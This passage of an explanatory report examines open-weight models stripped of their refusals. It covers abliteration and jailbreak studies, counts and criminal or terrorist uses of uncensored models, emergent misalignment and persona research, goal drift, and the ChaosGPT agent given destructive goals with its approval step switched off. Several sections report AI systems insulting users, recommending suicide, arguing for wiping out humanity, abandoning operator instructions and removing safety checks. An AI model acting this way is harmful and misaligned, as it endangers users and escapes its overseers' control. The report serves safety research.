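If stripping removes refusals and leaves knowledge alone, a stripped model should be about as dangerous as its knowledge allows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the "safety gap" as the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model after stripping. It measures this gap in five Llama 3 models (1 to 405 billion parameters) and five Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 to 72 billion).

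Ideally, one would ask a model truly dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. No public test of that kind exists, and publishing one would be dangerous in itself. The researchers measured two things separately and multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model answers correctly. The compliance rate is the share of requests it complies with from a new set of 1,111 harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The accuracy score excludes refusals by using whichever of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability, even if the model was more likely to begin with an apology. Epifantsev and colleagues found that a multiple-choice score contains almost no information about whether a model would refuse, which supports separating the two measures.

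Accuracy on biology rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and stripping hardly affected it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while stripped ones complied with up to 95%. Effective dangerous capability is accuracy multiplied by compliance, so for a model with 85% accuracy it rises from about 0.04 at 5% compliance to about 0.81 at 95%. A small model with 55% accuracy reaches only about 0.52 at 95% compliance.

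So the gap is about 0.77 for the large model and 0.50 for the small one. Before stripping, both score close to zero because multiplying by a very low compliance rate hides the difference in knowledge. Stripping raises compliance to a similar level in both, so the larger model's greater knowledge gives it a higher score. The gap therefore grows with size, and a developer that tests only the safety-trained version could release increasingly knowledgeable models and see the same low score each time.

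A small gap doesn't necessarily mean a model is safer. Llama 3.3 70B complied with far more of the harmful requests than its relatives even before stripping, which narrowed the gap because there was less refusal to remove.

The product of compliance and accuracy is only a proxy for dangerous capability. The two numbers come from different questions, and those in WMDP are harmless in themselves. As Dombrowski and colleagues point out, if a model is worse at the dangerous questions than at the harmless ones, the product exaggerates the danger. Guessing also distorts the scale. With four options, a model that knew nothing would get 25% right, and at 95% compliance it would score 0.24. Correcting for guesses lowers the small model's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.40 and the large model's from 0.85 to 0.80, so the large model appears twice as knowledgeable as the small one rather than one and a half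 times. Most importantly, picking the right option from four is very different from planning and completing a piece of work, so the score doesn't translate directly into an amount of harm.

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by measuring willingness and skill on the same task. They asked three programming models from Alibaba's Qwen family to rewrite safe code to include a common security flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database. The examples were meant for training software that detects such flaws. The model with 14 billion parameters refused every time, while the one with 3 billion almost never did.

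After abliteration, all three models almost always complied. The largest succeeded in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the source of the code, and the middle one, with 7 billion parameters, in 89% to 90%. The smallest succeeded in only 25% to 48%. It had complied from the beginning, and removing refusals could not give it the skill it lacked. The test covers one flaw in one programming language, and an easy one for a good model, but it is about the cleanest evidence available that refusals and ability are separate.

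### What stripping costs

Most of the scores above come from multiple-choice tests, which models answer with a single letter. Dombrowski and colleagues had models answer 100 harmless trivia questions in their own words, and found that fine-tuning did more damage than the multiple-choice scores had suggested. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated the answers, and the fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals. The loss was smaller in larger models. Abliteration made little difference to the quality of the answers.

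When fine-tuning on a few dozen examples weakens a model's abilities, a plausible reason is that the model learns to copy the examples' length, tone and carelessness as well as to comply. Better examples might reduce the loss. Abliteration uses no example answers, so the model has no example style to copy.

Other tests also found that abliteration reduces general knowledge only slightly. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compared removing the refusal direction with removing a random direction as a control. In six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, neither removal changed MMLU scores much. The largest drop was from 74.7% to 72.6%, in Qwen3-32B without its refusal direction.

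But a model can keep its test scores and still behave differently. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had two models and their abliterated copies predict whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall, over 18 weeks and 21,600 decisions. The task was unrelated to refusal and no model refused it, but the abliterated copies predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Google's Gemma 4 and 7.4 points for Qwen3. They also used fewer words that express uncertainty. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen, so the models did not uniformly become bolder.

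None of the models could predict share prices, so these were changes in inclination rather than skill. The same person made both abliterated copies, and a different version of the edit might have had other side effects. Still, a lean towards optimism could handicap an agent that has to judge whether a plan is working, and no multiple-choice exam would detect it.

### The jailbreak tax

Jailbreak prompts can do much more damage to the quality of answers than changes to the weights. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a neat way to measure the loss. It is hard to mark a recipe for a bomb, so they trained or instructed Llama models to refuse mathematics and biology questions, then broke those refusals with eight kinds of attack and marked the answers. They defined the tax as the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

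jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions the model answered, so a failed attack doesn't inflate the measured loss. The worst attacks, which had another model rewrite the question repeatedly, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. With a reduction that large, a model that normally solves 94% of school problems would solve about 8%. In one example, a model could solve a puzzle about cargo, but after the team changed the cargo to drugs and jailbroke the model, it answered 7 kilograms instead of 20, with a full and confident explanation.

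Fine-tuning the refusals away largely preserved accuracy. The artificial refusals in this experiment were probably easier to remove cleanly than a company's full safety training, but fine-tuning still preserved much more accuracy than the rewriting attacks did. The result also shows that the safety training itself did not cause the loss of accuracy, because fine-tuning recovered nearly all of it.

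Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models, up to 405 billion parameters, did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study at Anthropic, found smaller losses in more capable models. It tried 28 jailbreaks on five of the company's closed models, using five tests of science and biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. The strongest attack reduced Opus's accuracy by 2%. The method may partly explain the disagreement, since the Anthropic team tried ten ways of asking each question and counted the best result, as a determined attacker would. The models were also newer and much more capable than the Llama models.

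Performance fell more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need recall. Across the five models, the average loss was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the biology part of WMDP. In a preliminary trial on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%, which suggests that small errors add up over many steps.

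Much of this loss of ability comes from disguising requests to get past filters. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the question and answer in a cipher, and weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode it. Someone with a stripped model can ask in plain English.

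## Who publishes uncensored models, and who uses them?

Most people who want a stripped model can download one, because hobbyists have already published thousands. The models are fairly easy to count, but it is much harder to find out what people do with them, since only the user sees what happens on a private machine.

### Hobbyists and their reasons

Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, was one of the early publishers, releasing uncensored versions of Meta's Llama models in 2023. Hartford trained them on example conversations without refusals, so they never learned to refuse. In a blog post, Hartford called this a matter of ownership and control: "If I ask my model a question, I want an answer". A follow-up, *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, presented a counterargument that GPT-4 had written on request. Hartford acknowledged that both sides had a point but still considered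 the original argument correct. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supported the work with a grant and asked for no stake, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*.

The developer of a popular abliteration tool gave a more political reason in an interview for NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The developer objected that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, and warned that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, the models would entrench their power. The developer also compared a model to a search engine, which criminals will use along with everyone else. That comparison works reasonably well for a chatbot that answers questions, but less well for an agent, which can also carry out a plan.

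### How many there are

NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) counted uncensored models made by any method and found 3,471 originals published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Compression stores each weight less precisely, so the model takes less memory and can run on an ordinary computer.

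At least 1,055 accounts produced the original uncensored models, and 61% of them published only one. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. Deleting an original does little to make a model unavailable, because copies remain. One of those three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of its 936 models still circulate.

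In November 2025, a new tool automated most of the work of producing uncensored models, and the average number of original uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. New applications built on such models had begun to increase months earlier, when it became easy to install a model with a single command. 10a Labs concludes that convenience matters more to application developers than the number of models available, and the timing is some evidence for this.

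*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 pages for uncensored models on Hugging Face, with a total of 43.1 million downloads by September 2025. By comparison, a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Download counts don't measure the number of users. Someone who runs a model on a new rented machine each week downloads it each time, while copies shared privately aren't counted.

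Higher figures exist, but they are misleading as measures of how much stripping goes on. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models, but it counted any model without proper safeguards, a reasonable definition for studying crime that also includes models nobody stripped. The most popular, with almost 20 million downloads, was the French company Mistral's first base model, which had no safeguards to strip.

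| Source | Data up to | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Models judged to lack safeguards, including some that never had any |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Pages matching terms such as "uncensored" and "roleplay", including copies |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 and 8,164 | Originals and compressed copies, sorted by an AI model |
| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models listed as abliterated |

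Uncensored models on Hugging Face refuse more often than the ones researchers strip in the laboratory. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. Lin and colleagues found rates of 69% and 23% in a larger sample. Some hobbyists presumably strip models badly, and a search for words like "roleplay" also turns up models whose makers weren't particularly interested in removing refusals.

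Most of these models are also small. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a home computer. Kimi K3 is about 350 times as large.

### Stripped models as a service

Someone who wants a larger uncensored model without buying the hardware can pay a company to run it. Such hosting was rare until recently. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 offered by a major service that sells access to many companies' models. Another company had Hartford make an uncensored version of a Mistral model, which it sells alongside mainstream ones. 10a Labs found that hobbyists then repackaged that version 73 times. The commercial product therefore circulated in the same way as the amateur ones.

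A better-known case began on 14 August 2026, when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. The model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned, and Z.AI wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. It published the weights on 28 August, as Cornelißen (2026) recounts in *GLM-5.3*. Three days later, a startup in Palo Alto, California, launched a version stripped of its safety training.

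*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a startup's launch of a model with its refusals removed. The startup advertises it for offensive hacking, testing other AI systems and similar work that other models refuse. It says removing the refusals left the original model's reasoning, coding and agentic abilities unchanged, but this is a marketing claim, not a test result. A spokesperson said the company's models still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Wright also reports that the company launched a cheaper version in October, the same week researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites.

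The original GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to Cornelißen, far more than a home computer has, but the startup's customers can work from a web browser. A host regains some of the control that a developer gives up by publishing weights, though how much this helps depends on whether the host wants to use it. The startup offers customers tools for setting their own limits and is working on ways to prevent violence, but it had no robust identity checks at launch, as SC Media (2026) noted in a summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

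The company's co-founder argues that defenders have to imitate attackers to keep up with them. Some security firms find the stripped models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models for the job. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

### What people use them for

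Stripped models have legitimate uses. Carleo and colleagues used them to write flawed code for training software to detect security holes. A researcher at a US counterterrorism center told NPR that the police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Writers and role-players want characters and scenes that mainstream models won't produce.

Other users are just tired of mistaken refusals. Wright reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about biology and computer security. Such refusals are a real drawback of safety training, but people who encounter them don't usually need a model that refuses nothing. Hugging Face's staff got around them by running GLM-5.2, and Hadetskyi and colleagues showed that refusals can be removed mainly in one field.

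The broadest evidence about use comes from software published on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications there that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, security tools 16%, and document-processing programs 16%. Another 92 were for sexual role-play or stories.

The company classified 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. That figure may be unreliable, because an AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments. The category included hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators. The remaining 75% were classified as "ambiguous", so the scheme had no category for plainly harmless programs. Most of the applications also seem to be obscure. Together they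 had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, or around seven each.

A survey of GitHub misses private use, and so does nearly every other method. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable computers running open-weight models in 130 countries, outside the monitoring that commercial providers do by default. Nearly half let the model use tools. Most of these machines may well be running ordinary models for ordinary purposes, and the scan can't show how much of their activity is harmful.

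### Criminal chatbots

Criminals have been able to buy chatbots advertised as unrestricted for several years. Sellers marketed two of the best known, WormGPT and FraudGPT, for writing scam messages and malicious code. According to Lin and colleagues, WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, an early open-weight model. GPT-J is another model that lacked safeguards from the start, so building WormGPT on it would not have required stripping any.

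Products such as WormGPT and FraudGPT now compete with free alternatives. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced members were helping newcomers build their own substitutes for these products. 10a Labs found a similar pattern on GitHub. Malicious tools there were usually standard programs built around someone else's uncensored model, and the developers supplied the harmful purpose through instructions and design. Making such a tool takes some programming but no skill in modifying model weights.

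On the forums, people mainly wanted erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking. Lin and colleagues also found 52 websites running on uncensored models. One reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. Some of the erotic role-play on such services involves the sexual abuse of children, a serious crime that discussions of AI catastrophe tend to leave out.

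Evidence of more violent plans is mostly anecdotal. A monitoring group told NPR that an anonymous user in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended an abliteration tool to a user who wanted AI to make scam calls, though the user may never have followed the advice.

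### A test with terrorist requests

The organization Tech Against Terrorism ran the pilot study mentioned earlier, in which stripped models had almost no guardrails. In 2026, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from four closed and 23 open-weight models from the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Two of the open-weight models were stripped versions that third parties had published on ordinary model-sharing sites.

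The organization had listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, and the pilot covered 26 of them. Each test was one written request and one answer, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal. The testers worded each request three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and with a harmless purpose such as research.

The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% opened with a warning or refusal but then supplied the content. Compliance rose from 17% for openly harmful requests to 42% for those presented as research. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with agents and autonomous operations.

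About a third of all responses gave practical help towards a weapon or an attack meant to kill many people, and went further than a web search would have. Most of that help must have come from models that nobody had stripped, because the two stripped models produced about 7% of all responses if every model gave the same number. Stripping made compliance nearly certain, but a user who lied about being a researcher could often get help from an unmodified model.

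Tech Against Terrorism regards its figures as lower bounds, because a determined user would try more than once. That is fair for the ordinary models, but the stripped models' figures had little room to rise. Each stripped model probably answered only about 90 requests, so the difference between 89% and 100% doesn't mean much. The testers also checked the accuracy of answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives, and concluded that nine of the 27 models had given at least some accurate, usable instructions. Only two models were stripped, so at least seven of those nine still had whatever safeguards they came with.

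### What terrorists gain

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a tracker of real incidents. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant in a plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 different tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, though AI didn't necessarily cause them. The organization's account of these cases doesn't identify any of the tools as a stripped model. NPR points out that people have also planned mass violence with popular chatbots that still had their guardrails, so the tracker shouldn't be treated as a count of harm from stripping. It also lags behind events, since many cases come to light only when someone is arrested or prosecuted.

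Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, who write on terrorism, argued in 2026 that AI helps terrorists work more efficiently but does not transform what they do. In their view, many predicted threats are based on worst-case reasoning rather than demonstrated use, and terrorists have historically preferred technology that is accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt.

Tech Against Terrorism's director accepts nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion, that a stripped model on private hardware is the kind of technology terrorists would adopt because it is cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect. This is a good argument about small models, but the strongest open-weight models are neither cheap nor simple to run. They require either a great deal of hardware or trust in a company that hosts them, so a terrorist who wants secrecy has to settle for a weaker model.

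## Does a model that never refuses want to do harm?

In the cases of misuse described so far, a person had the harmful purpose and the model supplied the text. Whether a stripped model could have a harmful purpose of its own depends on what "purpose" means. Compliance is doing what the user asks, such as writing a scam email on request. Disposition is what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for it, such as suggesting a bank robbery to someone who asks how to earn money quickly. A goal is an outcome that the model keeps working towards over many steps. An agent that spends days breaking into bank accounts, and picks each step because it brings in more money, has a goal.

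Stripping changes compliance. There is little evidence that it also lets out a hostile character.

### What stripped models do when nobody asks for harm

The most direct way to look for a hostile character in a model is to question it. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) reports interviews with abliterated models about hypothetical situations, some of which involved a victim. The models' answers mostly described them as tools for providing information and deferred to the user's choices. One answer included the line "the responsibility for the act lies with you". Another supported both the user's plan and the victim's right to safety. These answers are indifferent rather than malicious, but they are only a handful of quotations in an appendix, and what a model outputs about itself is a poor guide to how it will behave.

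The main experiment gave models a way to leave a conversation and counted how often they used it, mostly on harmful requests. After abliteration, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B refused less, but its estimated rate of leaving without refusing rose from 3% to as much as 31%. That looks like a surviving aversion to harm, but I would not rely on it heavily, either as evidence of that aversion or as a reason to expect stripped agents to abandon harmful tasks.

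The rise appeared with only some ways of offering the exit. When the researchers paused the conversation to ask whether the model would rather leave, two of the three stripped copies left less often than the original. Part of the rise also comes from how the estimate is calculated. For two of the three methods, it multiplies the share of answers that aren't refusals by the share of exits, so it goes up when refusals fall, even if the model leaves no more often.

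An informal test, *What happens when we remove safety-conscious refusal tendencies from a model*, had two copies of Google's Gemma 4 31B talk to each other for up to 50 turns, then repeated this with two stripped copies. When told they had complete freedom, both pairs drifted into the same kind of repetitive farewells. A simple program could still tell the transcripts apart by their word choice about 80% of the time. The clearest difference was in compliance with harmful requests. When the opening message invited the models to scheme, deceive or harm, the original soon raised safety concerns, while the stripped version discussed how to take over the world.

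In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested an internal OpenAI version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and had been trained to answer every request. They asked it 44 questions that didn't require harmful answers and judged 7% of its answers misaligned, meaning the answers showed malice towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. In about half of those, the model recommended suicide, with instructions, to a user who had asked how to handle an ordinary life problem. Most of the rest were unprompted insults and reckless advice.

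This is a horrible but narrow change in disposition. The model had learned to produce insults and self-harm instructions on request, and it sometimes produced them when nobody had asked. Further fine-tuning on harmless human-written data raised the rate of these unrequested answers to as much as three times its original level, but they were still of the same few kinds. Hobbyists who train a model on harmful examples could plausibly cause a similar problem, and the model's own users would be the most exposed to it.

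### GPT-4chan

A developer can also directly train a model to be nasty. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-J on more than three years of posts from "Politically Incorrect", a 4chan message board notorious for racism. The new model, GPT-4chan, produced abuse even when nobody asked for it. Kilcher used it to run bots that posted about 15,000 messages on the board in a day. He then put the model on Hugging Face, which soon blocked downloads.

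GPT-J had no refusals to strip, so GPT-4chan's offensiveness came from the millions of hateful posts it was then trained on. GPT-4chan also had no goal. It answered each thread in the style of the board and pursued nothing from one thread to the next.

### Emergent misalignment

Three years later, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) recounts that the fine-tuned model encouraged users to give themselves electric shocks, recommended violence as a fast source of income and argued for wiping out humanity. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which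 training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly far outside it.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the effect did not arise in two controls, where the team trained on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching a class. The second control used the same kind of flawed code, so the flaws alone can't be the cause, and the apparent intention behind them seems to matter.

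Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o to accept harmful requests, and it became compliant without being hostile. It accepted far more harmful requests than the insecure-code model, which still refused most of them, but it was much less likely to give malicious answers to ordinary questions.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that it wasn't specific to code. Training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had a larger effect than training on code. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect in OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

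The team ran the same experiments on versions that had never had safety training. After fine-tuning, these versions were about as misaligned as the safety-trained ones. After reinforcement learning, they were substantially more misaligned. So a lack of refusals doesn't create a hostile disposition, but it may make it easier to train a model to have one.

### How open-weight models respond

Results for open-weight models vary a great deal. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent. Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, in which they fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior, one of them hostility to humanity, on questions outside the subject of the training. Their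 measure is the share of the available room for deterioration that the model used up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that went from 10% hostile answers to 55% would have a shift of 0.45 / 0.90, or 0.5. The table gives each model's average shift over the datasets, next to the change in how often it refused.

| Model | Shift towards anti-human answers | Change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
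|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.46 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 | −4.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.25 | +3.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.24 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.07 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Refusal rates hardly moved, and both Gemma 3 models became more hostile while refusing slightly more. This is good evidence that disposition and compliance can change separately. Copies trained on the same questions with good answers barely changed, so the questions themselves didn't cause the hostility.

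The two newest models were the least affected, but that is not enough to conclude that developers have fixed the problem. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method reached only part of its network. Ministral, the most affected model, also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparently malicious behavior may come from reduced ability. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

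The original insecure-code dataset produced an average rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions across these eight open-weight models. It did make them more discriminatory, which those questions don't measure. This is the most famous version of the experiment, and citing it as proof that a few flawed programs will turn any model against humanity overstates the result.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. They also cast doubt on how quickly it can be reversed. Wang and colleagues had found that fewer than 200 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers, but in Rao and colleagues' experiments, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length.

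### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that the model learned to represent villains during pre-training. The training data includes many novels, scripts and forum arguments, and predicting them requires some representation of the people who speak in them. Fine-tuning that rewards bad advice can easily succeed by strengthening a character who gives bad advice, which also strengthens the character's other habits.

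Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training. The most influential one, which they called the "toxic persona", responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activations of an ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from those of the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other influential features related to sarcasm and satire.

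Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature caused an ordinary model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

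This experiment uses the same logic as the one that established the refusal direction and is about as convincing, but it doesn't show why training selects the villain. The control with the programming class suggests that the intention implied by the examples matters, while other researchers look to the training process itself. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards, so the pattern of damage is at least partly present in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that most explanations rely on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals, and instead examines whether the spread is surprising given the base model. Domingues and colleagues point out that supporters of each account have used different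 models and data, so nobody has really tested the accounts against one another.

### A goal in the instructions or in the weights

A hostile disposition still doesn't give an agent a specific goal. Someone who wants an agent to pursue a destructive goal can write it into the instructions, as ChaosGPT's creator did, or try to train it into the weights. Writing instructions is far easier because it requires no training.

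*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) found that personas held up better on average when they came from training than when they came from instructions. When researchers told the models to stop role-playing and answer as themselves, the instructed personas frequently collapsed into the usual helpful assistant. The study used three small open-weight models and 11 personas, one of them a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-looking advice.

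The saboteur's malice was also directed at its own user, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a model. The saboteur version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.9% on the MMLU exam, down from 67.4%, probably in part because its training encouraged subtly wrong answers. A person building a hostile agent needs one that is honest and useful to its operator and harmful to everybody else. A model with emergent misalignment that gives bad advice to whoever is talking to it will give bad advice to the operator too, so a compliant model with a harmful instruction is the better tool.

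An instructed goal has to last through a long run, but models tend to drift out of characters they are told to play. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters to seven models, including HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Over more than 100 rounds of conversation, the models moved back towards their default behavior, and did so faster when they had tasks to do than when they were chatting about themselves. At first, the models complied with more unsafe requests when assigned a character than when not, but this difference shrank as the conversation went on.

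Models have kept to their goals better than to their characters. In a *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a fixed objective in a share-trading simulation and put various pressures on them to abandon it. All of the agents drifted under some conditions, though the best kept closely to its goal for up to 100,000 tokens. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

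The newer models had a different weakness. When they took over a run in which a weaker agent had already drifted, many of them, including Qwen3-235B, the only open-weight model in the test, continued its mistakes. Qwen3-235B also kept pursuing its old goal after the researchers replaced the instruction with the opposite one, which suggests that an agent's past actions can influence it more than its operator's current instructions.

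Those goals were morally mild, and a destructive goal would conflict with what developers train models to value. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a conflict in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They told three coding agents to put speed or convenience ahead of security, or the reverse, and planted comments in the code that argued for the other side. In one test, GPT-5 mini was told to skip a security check to save time, and by the ninth of 12 tasks it was disobeying in every run. It kept following the instruction when the instruction favored security. The other two agents rarely drifted in that test.

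If stripped models keep the values that cause this drift, a destructive instruction might lose its effect in the same way. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 hardly changed its moral judgments, which is some reason to think stripped models do keep these values. But a model can judge an act wrong and still carry it out, and none of these drift studies used a stripped model.

### Is the model only playing a villain?

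A natural objection is that the model is only imitating the evil computers in the stories it was trained on, because someone has given it that role. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Strengthening the toxic persona in GPT-4o produced what Wang and colleagues describe as a comically evil character, and some misaligned reasoning models generated the phrase "bad boy persona" before their answers.

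The claim that the model is only playing a villain is harder to defend. Maiya and colleagues compare an instructed persona to an actor on stage and a trained one to the actor's behavior offstage. Their trained models mostly stayed in character when told to drop the act. The philosopher and computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues argue that the helpful assistant is itself a role that the underlying model plays. If so, the villain is no less real than the assistant whose work people rely on every day.

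The usual reply is that an agent's actions have the same effects whether it wants to do harm or is only playing a character. A deleted database is gone even if the agent was in character when it deleted it. Readers of GPT-4chan's posts saw the same abuse whatever was happening inside the model. This seems clearly right as a point about harm.

The objection does matter for predicting what an agent will do. A model that imitates fictional villains may also imitate their bad planning, announcing its schemes and choosing dramatic steps over effective ones. The model can also drop the role halfway through, as the instructed personas often did. Nearly all the evidence on emergent misalignment consists of answers to questions, which are a poor substitute for observing what a model does. Wang and colleagues trained some models to cheat on programming tasks. These models gave no misaligned answers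 to the main set of questions, but in other tests they were more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of their task.

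## What happened when an agent was told to destroy humanity?

A single sentence of instructions can give an agent a hostile goal. In April 2023, an anonymous programmer told an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity and posted a video of the result on YouTube. The agent searched the web for powerful bombs, failed to get help from a second agent, and wrote two tweets.

### Auto-GPT and the five goals

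ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, a free scaffold that the game designer Toran Bruce Richards had released on 30 March 2023. Auto-GPT was one of the first popular tools of this kind, and the ChaosGPT video appeared less than a week after its release, on 5 April. Making such a scaffold didn't take much expertise. According to Fortune (2023), an investor who was not a software developer built BabyAGI, a simpler rival.

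Someone who starts Auto-GPT gives it a name, a character and up to five goals. ChaosGPT's character was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", and its creator used all five goals:

1. wipe out the human race
2. dominate the world
3. spread chaos
4. manipulate people in order to control them
5. become immortal

A user copied the goals and a one-line explanation of each into *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The third explanation described an AI that caused chaos for its own amusement. The goals resemble a film villain's and don't fit together very well, since an agent that destroyed humanity would have nobody left to control.

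Auto-GPT then ran the model in the usual agent loop. In each cycle, the model wrote short passages labeled thoughts, reasoning, plan and criticism, then chose an action for Auto-GPT to carry out. According to Futurism, ChaosGPT could browse the web, read and write files, run code and communicate with other GPT agents.

By default, Auto-GPT waited for its user to approve each action. ChaosGPT's creator turned this off by choosing "continuous mode". According to The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, Auto-GPT's developers called that mode "potentially dangerous" because the program might run forever or do things its user wouldn't normally authorize.

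### What the agent did

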